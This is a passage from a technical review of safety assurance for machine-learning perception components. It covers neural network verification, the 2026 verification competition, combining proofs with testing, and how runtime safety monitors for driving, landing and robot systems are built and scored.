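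A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in x. Over this range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at least (x − 0.5)/2. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.75, which is closer to the true maximum but still too high.

The verifier can now split the problem at x = 0, where neuron a switches on. If x is negative, both neurons output zero and so does the network. If x is positive, a equals x exactly and b is at least x − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. Both cases meet the requirement, so the proof is complete. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, computes a bound, splits the cases where it is too loose, and repeats. A verifier could also prove the requirement with plain ranges by repeatedly halving the interval of x, but it would need ten pieces.

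### Aircraft collision avoidance

An exact solver can in principle settle any such question about a ReLU network. Once it fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and linear programming can settle that case. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle for early solvers.

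*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs and reduces the number of splits. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which builds on the method, the solver lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, corrects the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron only when necessary. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

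The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Goodloe cites as a learned function with exact requirements. It consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the two aircraft and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A requirement might be that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "no turn needed" must not have the lowest score. Both the situation and the restriction on the scores can be written as inequalities between a few numbers.

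Researchers now use ten such properties as a standard test. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so about a quarter of the claims were false.

### The 2026 verification competition

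*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a main track of 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. The table shows its results on a selection of the problems.

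| Networks | Weights | What may vary | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Five flight measurements | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, classifies photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, classifies small pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | Every pixel, slightly | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
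| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 of its range | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, by up to 1–15 units | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Whole main track | | | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on the functions it uses as well as its size. The winner proved every property of a network with 138 million weights, but only 123 of 200 for transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights, whose internal functions are harder to bound than ReLUs. Splitting also matters a great deal. SuperSimple, a minimal tool that uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved 544 properties, and the winner proved 1,982.

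The 94 per cent depends on which problems people submit. The winner settled 63 per cent of one new set of 60 problems, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. The networks in that set had been specially trained to make proofs easier, which reduces accuracy. One of them classified 57 per cent of a standard set of small pictures correctly, an accuracy too low for a detector in a car. The verifier could prove for only 35 per cent of the pictures that changing every pixel by up to 8/255 would not change the answer.

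Verifiers are also software and can be wrong. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second without a wrong answer. The organisers may have missed some errors, because a tool that wrongly reports a proof loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, in tenth place, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. No rival refuted any of them, but the designers of that set had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

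Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary of Y can change from one machine to another. As with tests, engineers therefore have to repeat the proof on the version they install in the car.

The competition's new file format can express properties that involve several networks. In principle, engineers could use it to prove that a retrained network's outputs differ from the old one's by no more than a stated amount for any input in a given region. Such a proof would not need labels or test recordings.

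### Why a proof about pixels does not cover fog

Most of the image problems in the competition concern robustness to small changes. X contains every image that differs from one photograph by at most a fixed amount in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that keep the photograph's label. For a pedestrian detector, a proof would show that no change of this size makes the detector miss the pedestrian.

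A proof that covers changes of up to 8 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, may not cover the same scene in fog. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has brightness 40 against a wall of 180. If fog of brightness 200 replaces half the light from the scene, the coat rises to 120 and the wall to 190. The coat's pixels have then changed by 80, ten times the limit in the proof.

Engineers also cannot simply enlarge the region to 80, because it would then include an image in which the coat and the wall both have brightness 110. No detector could find the pedestrian in that image, so a counterexample in such a region would not show a fault in the network. The larger region would still leave out an image of the same person one step to the left.

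Engineers would like X to be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, in any weather. No formula defines that set, which is the problem Goodloe raised with the hummingbird, and a verifier can only prove properties that someone can state formally. A verifier can also prove robustness around a photograph with the wrong label, which shows that the network gives that wrong label to every image in the region checked.

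Some of the competition's problems describe images through a few physical quantities instead. In one set, the variable is the position of a camera in a mapped room, and software works out the range of values each pixel can take as the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of the 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a second neural network generates pictures of a taxiway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats this generator and the aircraft's controller as one network with four inputs. Several tools settled all 60 problems, 59 of them with proofs.

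This gives the engineer a region described in physical terms, such as "up to two metres left of the centre line". But the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a wet taxiway, the proof does not apply to one. Showing that its pictures are faithful to real ones again requires testing.

### The case for adding a monitor

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that a network on its own cannot have the guarantee that a safety-critical system needs. They do not mean a guarantee that it never fails, which they consider infeasible because nobody can foresee everything in the environment. They mean a statistical one:

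$$P(\text{error rate in operation} \le \varepsilon) > 1-\delta$$

Engineers can have confidence 1 − δ that the network errs on at most a fraction ε of the inputs it receives in use.

Their argument starts from the lack of a specification. A network's failures are so easy to find that Rushby's idea of possibly perfect software does not seem to apply. Some error would remain even after ideal training, because no detector can agree with two people who label the same shape in the mist differently. Verification does not rule out the remaining failures, because it proves properties of limited input regions and, in their account, does not scale to the networks that industry uses. Testing finds faults but does not show that none are left.

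The point about scale has weakened since 2023, as the result for 138 million weights shows, though some of those 18 problems changed only a single pixel. A broader problem is that the zero-failure bound already gives a stand-alone network a guarantee of this form. A perception network's error rate is usually too high for the guarantee to be useful, and neither a proof nor a test lowers it. On this reading, the argument is convincing for demanding objectives, but it does not rule out that a good network could meet a modest one, such as Pai's, by itself.

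Bensalem and colleagues propose running the network with a runtime monitor, which can lower the rate of accepted errors by rejecting some inputs. To build the monitor, engineers record the network's internal values for many inputs and note whether each answer was right. They group similar records and enclose each group in a box, which sets a range for each internal value. In operation, the monitor accepts an answer if the internal values fall in a box around right answers and rejects it if they fall in a box around wrong ones.

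The guarantee then has two parts. One limits the share of wrong answers within each box, based on the recorded inputs in that box, and the other limits the chance that a future input falls outside all the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to later work to combine the two into the formula above.

Bounding the error rate in each box may take a lot of data. If a positive box receives 1,000 new independent inputs and the network answers them all correctly, the error rate in that box is below about 3 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. With 100 boxes, however, about five of these bounds could be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all 100 at once, engineers need 99.95 per cent confidence in each, which raises the bound to 7.6 in 1,000. The inputs must be new because engineers drew the boxes to fit the old ones. As with Patel and Jung's thresholds, the guarantee means little unless engineers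 also report how many answers get through.

### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

Proof and testing can also share the work. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, divide a program's inputs into regions. Where a solver can prove that the program always behaves correctly, they run no tests. All the failures must then lie in the remaining region R. If a share w of inputs falls in R, and the program fails on a share p<sub>R</sub> of those, then

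$$P(\text{failure}) = w \times p_R$$

To show that this is below an objective τ, testers have to show that p<sub>R</sub> is below τ/w. By the rule of three, that takes 3w/τ failure-free runs inside R for 95 per cent confidence. The table gives the number of runs for an objective of one in a billion.

| Share of inputs left unproved (w) | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
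| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | None |

Ray and Thakkar illustrate the method with a small safety monitor that receives a whole number. Below 50 it always reports "safe", and from 50 upwards it evaluates a condition too complicated for the solver. Small numbers are much more common, so only 0.57 per cent of inputs are 50 or more. A single solver query proves the other 99.43 per cent. By the formula, about 17 million runs on the remainder would be enough to meet the objective of one in a billion.

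The saving depends on being able to produce inputs in R on demand. Ray and Thakkar can calculate them because they have a formula for the distribution of each input. Testers who can only wait for such inputs to turn up still have to go through 3 billion inputs.

The method also requires a known input distribution. The proof is valid for any distribution, but w depends on which one is used. Suppose engineers put w at 1 in 1,000 and complete the 3 million runs, but the region turns out to make up 1 in 100 inputs where customers use the system. The bound on the failure rate is then ten times higher, at one in 100 million. Ray and Thakkar assume that the distribution is exactly right and leave the case where engineers estimate it from data for future work. Their 126 test programs, taken from a public collection, had no usage records, so they assumed a distribution in which small inputs are the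 most common. Their tool worked out the exact rate for 59 of these programs, compared with 51 for a method that used proof alone. They found that plain sampling is more efficient when failures are common, above roughly 1 in 100.

All of their test programs work with whole numbers, and none is a neural network, but the arithmetic would be the same for one. When branch-and-bound runs out of time, it leaves some pieces of the input region proved and others undecided, and engineers could sample in the undecided pieces. That could suit a network like those in ACAS Xu, provided someone knows how often real encounters fall into the undecided pieces. It would not suit a pedestrian detector, which has no meaningful region to prove.

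In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) avoid this obstacle by proving properties of the system around the network. Their simulated car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera that stands in for a learned component, and uses the median of the three readings. The makers of the radar and the laser guarantee the accuracy of these sensors under stated conditions. The median always lies between the radar and laser readings, so it is accurate when both of them are, whatever the camera reports. The proof therefore needs no claim about the camera. Vin and colleagues also prove that a simple safety filter always orders full braking when the measured distance is too short.

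The sensor guarantees apply in 35 per cent of the simulated cases, so testing can focus entirely on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could claim that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases, compared with 91.55 per cent from testing the whole system. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall, proof covered 53 per cent of cases and the bound rose from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent. The upper bound on the failure rate fell from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent, close to the ratio of 0.47 given by Ray and Thakkar's formula.

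The researchers spent a long time writing the proofs for the car by hand. For the drone, an AI coding assistant wrote them in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean confirmed them. The results still depend on the sensor makers' guarantees and on assumptions about how well the vehicles respond to commands. The tested part of each claim holds only for the simulator.

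## Runtime monitors and how they are measured

A runtime monitor checks a component in service, where inputs have no labels, so it has to rely on indirect signs of error. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) sorts monitors mainly by where they look for these signs: in the input, inside the network, in the output or in the readings of other sensors.

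### What a monitor can observe

The simplest monitors check only the operating conditions, not the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The monitor takes six numbers that an aircraft's other sensors can supply: the distance to the runway, two angles that describe the approach path, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. It compares each number with a fixed range, for example 0.08 to 3 nautical miles for the distance. If any number is out of range, the system discards the image before the network processes it. Engineers can verify such rules as they would verify the landing-gear program. However, the monitor covers only what the sensors measure. The ODD in this study also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but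 the data contained no weather readings, so the monitor could not check for fog or rain.

Another monitor in the same study examines the image itself. The researchers computed four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and marked its extremes, for example the rarest 1 per cent, as unfamiliar. In operation, the monitor computes the same four properties for each new image and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme. This is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which tries to recognise inputs that differ from the training data. A more elaborate form uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between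 an image and its reconstruction triggers the alarm. Neither method needs access to the monitored network, but without that access they cannot identify which unfamiliar images the network handles well.

#### Neuron activation patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes monitoring the neurons inside the network. A ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on. After training, engineers choose one layer, run the training images through the network again and record which neurons are on for each image as a string of ones and zeros. They group the strings by class, such as "pedestrian". If the network later classifies an image as "pedestrian" but the image's string is not in the pedestrian group, the monitor raises an alarm.

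Suppose the layer has four neurons, and the training images of pedestrians produced only the patterns 1101, 1100 and 0101. A new image that produces 1100 passes, while one that produces 0010 triggers the alarm. The pattern 1111 is also new, but it differs from 1101 in only one place, and requiring an exact match would cause many false alarms. Engineers can therefore accept any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most a given number of places, called the Hamming distance. Accepting one difference admits 1111 and still excludes 0010. However, it admits 10 of the 16 possible patterns in total, so a monitor for such a small layer would rarely raise an alarm. Real layers have far more neurons, and the data structure that stores the patterns has a practical limit of around 200 neurons. For larger layers, engineers monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the answer.

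An alarm from this monitor means that the network reached its answer in a way that no training example supports, though the answer may still be right. Other monitors record the range of values that each neuron took in training, like the boxes that Bensalem and colleagues drew around right and wrong answers. A few misclassified training images can stretch these ranges a long way. One network tested in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out misclassified images raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent on average, and its alarms were right as often as before.

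EASA's guidance lists the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation as things to monitor, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The paper proposes checking whether that representation contains the features on which the network normally relies, and discarding the output if it does not.

Internal representations can also support rules about time. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that turns each camera image into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. In its example, the reference images show an empty robot gripper, and every new image must stay within a distance of 0.409 of the nearest reference. The distances for four successive images were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403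 and 0.427, so the monitor reported a violation at the fourth, in which the gripper had grasped the object.

#### Implausible outputs

Objects do not normally vanish and reappear, so a detector that finds a car in one frame, loses it in the next and finds it again has probably made a mistake. A consistency monitor compares the bounding boxes in successive frames and raises an alarm when it finds such a gap, a box of an unlikely size, or a box that suddenly appears in the middle of the road.

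A monitor can also check the network's own confidence score, but networks are often highly confident when they are wrong. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes an alternative in which the network runs many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. If 10 runs in 100 give a different answer, the estimated certainty is 90 per cent. A moving car may not have time for the repeated runs. A second sensor can give stronger evidence. For example, a laser scanner can confirm that something stands where the camera network placed a pedestrian, though it cannot confirm that a round sign reads 50 rather than 80.

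#### Learning to predict failure

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor for a network that reads speed-limit signs. They started from 4,110 clean photographs and added haze and blur at five strengths each, which made 25 versions of the data set. They labelled all the images in each version according to the sign reader's accuracy on that version. The label was normal driving for an accuracy of at least 70 per cent, limited speed for 40 to 70 per cent, and stopping or handing over to a person for less than 40 per cent. They then trained the monitor, a second network, to predict the label from the image, and it was right for 92 per cent of test images.

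That figure needs care. Fifteen of the 25 versions were labelled "normal driving", so a monitor that always gave that label would score 60 per cent. The researchers also split the images at random, so the same photograph could be in the training data with light haze and in the test data with slightly more. Most importantly, the monitor learned how degraded an image is, not whether the sign reader misreads it. When the sign reader is 75 per cent accurate on a version, a quarter of its answers are wrong, but the correct label for that version is still "normal driving".

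### From the alarm to the fallback

An alarm is useful only if the system has a better option than trusting the network. The most common design switches to a simpler controller that does not depend on the network, but Ferreira and colleagues point out in their survey that such a controller is hard to build when the system has no other way to sense its surroundings. In many projects, the system therefore hands control to a person or brakes. Handing over control is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed. A car at 100 km/h, for example, travels 28 metres every second. Emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway.

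A milder response is to slow the vehicle, as in the sign example, so that the system gets more images of each sign before it has to act. If the monitor can identify the cause, the system may be able to repair the input, for instance by removing haze from the image, or use a backup sensor. Engineers can also store the images that caused alarms, label them later and use them for retraining, though this doesn't help the vehicle at the time of the alarm.

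The right fallback depends on what triggered the alarm. A bounding box that suddenly appears in front of the car may be a false detection or a child who has just run out from behind a van. A consistency monitor raises the same alarm for both. If the fallback is to brake, the child is safe and a false detection causes a needless stop. If the fallback is to ignore the box, the system may discard a correct detection of a child.

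### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and dangerous situations

An unusual input, a wrong output and a dangerous situation can each occur without the others, but people who design monitors often treat them as the same thing.

Guérin and colleagues brightened a photograph of a cat until it was almost white, far outside the range of the training images, and the network still identified the cat. The input was unusual, but the output was correct and nobody was in danger. When the detector misses the pedestrian on the far pavement, the output is wrong but nobody is in danger, and on a clear day the input is ordinary too. A situation can also be dangerous when the image is ordinary and the detector reports the pedestrian at once. For example, a pedestrian may step out from between parked cars ten metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which needs 23 metres to stop. In that case there is no unusual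 input or wrong output for a monitor of the detector to flag.

OOD detection looks for unusual inputs. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most research on it concerns images of things that belong to none of the network's classes, such as a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The network is always wrong about such images, but it can still be right about images that are unusual because of the weather or lighting. The network that recognised the bright cat was right about 94 per cent of the original images, 80 per cent at double brightness, 55 per cent at triple and 38 per cent at quadruple. There is no obvious point at which these images become out-of-distribution. If engineers draw the line at double brightness, the monitor blocks four correct answers for every error it catches at that level.

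Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection, where the model scope is the set of inputs that the network gets right. To see how well OOD detection could substitute for this, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one, on 27 combinations of data sets with two networks. Even where the unusual images were all of unknown classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most tests, because networks also make mistakes on ordinary images. It did worse with changed lighting, blur and deliberately manipulated images.

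The share of missed errors could be much larger in service than in these tests, because the tests contain far more unusual images than normal driving does. Suppose a network gets 7 per cent of ordinary images wrong and every unknown object wrong. If half of the test images show unknown objects, a perfect OOD detector misses about 7 per cent of all errors. If 1 in 100 images on the road shows an unknown object, the same detector misses about 87 per cent of all errors.

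Many OOD detectors are also poor at recognising unusual inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined popular methods that use a trained classifier's uncertainty or internal features. A classifier may be uncertain about an ordinary but ambiguous image, and an image with unusual internal features may still come from the same source as the training data. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove these problems.

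Judging how dangerous a perception error is requires information about the vehicle as well as the component's output. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that standard detection scores treat all errors equally, and proposes measuring the effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each one. For example, if an error delays the detection of a pedestrian from 40 metres to 25, a car at 50 km/h has to brake at 3.9 m/s² instead of 2.4 m/s² to stop in time. The same 15-metre delay hardly matters when the pedestrian is 150 metres away.

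### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures that put the monitor's benefits and costs on one scale. In their simplest form, each is a share of all n cases:

$$\text{safety gain}=\frac{\text{errors caught}}{n},\qquad \text{residual hazard}=\frac{\text{errors missed}}{n},\qquad \text{availability cost}=\frac{\text{correct outputs blocked}}{n}$$

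Suppose a detector processes 10,000 frames and gets 100 of them wrong. Its monitor catches 80 of the errors and raises 500 false alarms.

| | Output wrong | Output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 500 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,400 |

The safety gain is 80/10,000 = 0.008, the residual hazard is 0.002 and the availability cost is 0.05. Of the 9,420 outputs that the monitor accepts, 20 are wrong, an error rate of 0.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without the monitor.

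The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the component's error rate, here 0.01, because the monitor either catches an error or misses it. A large safety gain may therefore only mean that the component is poor. If a detector is wrong 20 per cent of the time and its monitor catches half the errors, the safety gain and the residual hazard are both 0.1, which is more than twelve times the safety gain in the example and fifty times the residual hazard.

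The measures also make it easy to compare a monitor with random rejection. Rejecting 580 frames at random would catch about 6 of the 100 errors, so the monitor in the example catches about 14 times as many. Rejecting every frame would reduce the residual hazard to zero, but with an availability cost of 0.99.

At ten frames a second, an availability cost of 0.05 means a false alarm every two seconds on average. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs because successive frames are alike. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, which lowers the availability cost but also delays the response to a real error.

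In their general form, the measures use scores instead of a simple count of errors. Engineers give every possible outcome a safety score and a mission score, which represents progress with the task. The safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it, and the residual hazard is the average with a perfect component minus the average with the monitor. Their sum is still fixed, because the average with the monitor cancels when the two are added. The choice of scores has a large effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which uses these measures to evaluate a monitor with readable rules, counts only hazardous misperceptions as errors. If 10 of the 100 errors in the example are hazardous and the monitor catches 4 of those, the safety gain is 0.0004 and the residual hazard 0.0006, even though the monitor catches 80 per cent of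 all the errors.

### An early benchmark

Researchers who propose a monitor usually report good results for it. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors under the same conditions. One rebuilt the input, one enclosed the network's internal activations in boxes, and one, called ODIN, adjusted the network's confidence scores and applied a threshold. The 79 test sets covered unknown classes, noise, damaged images, changes such as snow and fog, and deliberate manipulation.

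The researchers scored the monitors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. On unknown classes, the monitors scored between 0.01 and 0.23 and raised alarms on between 50 and 100 per cent of the ordinary images. The input monitor scored 0.81 for traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 for the same signs in thick fog. The researchers concluded that, overall, the monitors were no more accurate than random ones.

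Adding a monitor also lowered the traffic-sign classifier's score on ordinary images, from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64. The monitors took up about 96 per cent of the computing time. Better-tuned monitors on a modern network could do better, because the classifier was a small, old design with about 100,000 weights and the researchers set the alarm thresholds without examples of unusual images. However, people who deploy a monitor will not have examples of every unusual image.

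### Monitors for a landing system

Dario and colleagues tested a modern runway detector with three monitors in April 2026. One checked the approach path, one checked the four image properties, and one enclosed in boxes the internal values the network produced for correct detections. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or placed the bounding box too inaccurately.

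The detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images. The table gives the three measures for each combination of monitors. The last column shows what rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Approach path | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
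| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Path and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| Path and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| Image and internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement one another, since together they caught almost half of the errors and each added to the total. But monitors that rejected images at random would also complement one another in this sense. The monitors of the approach path and of the image properties caught only about 10 and 6 more errors than random rejection, differences small enough to be due to chance. Only the monitor of internal values clearly did better, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection. Among the images that the system still trusted, the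 share of errors fell from 20.2 per cent without a monitor to 18.1 per cent with the internal monitor, and to 17.7 per cent with all three, which together rejected 41 per cent of the images.

The approach-path monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions for which engineers have evidence. Rejecting the detector's output outside those conditions is therefore correct even if the output happens to be right, although the measure counts the rejection against the monitor. This reasoning does not justify the image monitor's rejections in this test. That monitor rejected 19 per cent of the images, probably because 22 training runways do not show the full variety of 79 others.

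The researchers then degraded the test images with fog, noise, blur and extra brightness, each at three strengths. The image monitor caught many more errors, but mostly because it rejected nearly every image. With slight noise, it rejected all the images, although the detector was right on 68 per cent of them. In thick fog, it rejected 95 per cent, although the detector was right on 71 per cent. That may be the proper response, since the ODD excludes fog, which the approach-path monitor could not detect without weather data. A medium frosted blur changed the four properties so little that the image monitor missed 85 per cent of the errors.

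The internal monitor did much worse on these images than on clean ones. Under heavy noise, the detector failed on 82 per cent of the images and the monitor caught 6 per cent of those failures. Dario and colleagues explain that whatever disturbs a network also affects a monitor of its internal values. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the internal monitor. They accept high rejection rates for abnormal images because such images are rare in practice, but conclude that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

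### Judging a monitor by what happens next

Counts of a monitor's errors do not include the effect of the fallback that an alarm triggers. In their work on metrics, Guérin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that checked image contrast and the consistency of the detector's bounding boxes. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers disturbed the camera image. If the monitor raised an alarm, the car stopped for the rest of the run.

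The monitor seemed much better when measured by frames than by accidents and driving time. By frames, its safety gain was 0.187, its residual hazard was 0.060 and its availability cost was 0.065. By accidents and driving time, its safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075 and its availability cost was 0.8. Without the monitor, about 8 of the 53 runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these collisions, but it also removed 80 per cent of the driving time, because a false alarm early in a run removed all the frames that followed. The 0.8 is partly a product of the simulation, since a car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose much less driving time.

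A false alarm can also be dangerous. The same researchers tested a monitor for a drone that must choose an emergency landing place in a city. The monitor rejected 80 per cent of the unsafe places, but when the researchers measured the safety of the drone's final choice, the safety gain was only 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. If the monitor rejects a good landing place and the drone has no other, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. For some images, the monitor made the outcome worse.

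Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured the effect of false alarms on simulated robot arms. They saved the full simulation state at regular points, then restored it and tried different responses from the same moment, 128,340 times in all, to see whether an alarm at that moment could still have helped. With one of the control networks, 66 of 481 attempts failed. By a cautious estimate, carrying on had at least an even chance of success at some saved point in only 14 of the failures. Allowing a fixed recovery movement as well, in which the robot pauses, releases the object and pulls back, raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response reached an even chance at any saved point, although some of those attempts might still have succeeded.

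The remaining option is to stop and start again. An alarm during a failing attempt saves the time the robot would have wasted on it, while an alarm during a good attempt forces a reset and a new attempt. Since there were about six good attempts for every failing one, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would leave the robot worse off if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of good attempts. The real monitors passed on conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. When the time saved was weighed against the resets and repeated attempts, no monitor did better than never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons.

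Monitors have improved since 2021. *ReAP* (2026) compares seven monitors on three tasks with real robots. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good attempts not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Its own method, which learns to recognise failures and to predict them from the robot's planned actions, scored 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. No other monitor was reliable on all three tasks. One that combines OOD detection with the uncertainty of the robot's actions scored 0.80 on the cubes but 0.51 on the cloth. A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 0.90 can still raise a false alarm in one good attempt out of ten.

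The limit of 2 to 3 per cent applies to robots whose failures only waste time. In general, an alarm is worth acting on if the harm it prevents, multiplied by the chance that it is right, exceeds the harm of a false alarm, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. In the example of 10,000 frames, the monitor caught 80 errors and raised 500 false alarms, so it is worth using if an uncaught error does more than 6.25 times as much harm as a needless intervention. Missing a pedestrian in the lane ahead does far more harm than that, compared with slowing gently. But an emergency stop on a motorway is more dangerous than missing a pedestrian on the far pavement.

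## Transparent monitors and the evidence they provide

Many of the monitors in the last section caught only a few more errors than random rejection would have. A monitor whose rules people can read may still be useful before a vehicle enters service, because they describe the conditions in which the component fails. Engineers can use that description to set the limits of the ODD and to argue in an assurance case that the component is safe enough within those limits.

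A monitor is transparent only if the rules a person reads are the ones the system executes. After-the-fact explanations do not meet this condition, because engineers keep an opaque model and fit a simpler one, called a surrogate, to its outputs. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp object that a surrogate only approximates the original model. Suppose a neural network monitors a detector, and a surrogate with four readable rules agrees with that network on 97 images in 100. A reviewer can check all four rules and still not know what the network does on the other three images, where it may miss a dangerous error. If the system ran the four rules itself, the monitor might perform worse, but the reviewer would be checking the rules it actually uses.

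### Trees, formulas and activation checks

The most common readable design is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots* (2023) describes a tree that identifies failures in a robot. The explanation for each verdict is the list of questions and answers that led to it.

A tree can also give an error rate instead of a verdict. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, did this for a component that recognises types of blood cell. They built their trees with samples from 33 donors, then used samples from 33 other donors to estimate the error rate at each leaf with 99 per cent confidence. They removed any leaf with fewer than 200 cells (50 for some cell types). At that confidence, 200 cells without an error support a claim that the error rate is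 below 2.3 per cent, and 50 support a claim that it is below 8.8 per cent. These limits assume that the cells are independent, although each donor supplied about 65,000 of them.

Trees have sharp boundaries. If a tree splits at 40 metres, a pedestrian at 39.9 metres can get a very different error rate from one at 40.1, and slight measurement noise can change the verdict. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) is about this problem, which the fuzzy rules described below avoid.

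#### Learned ODD monitors

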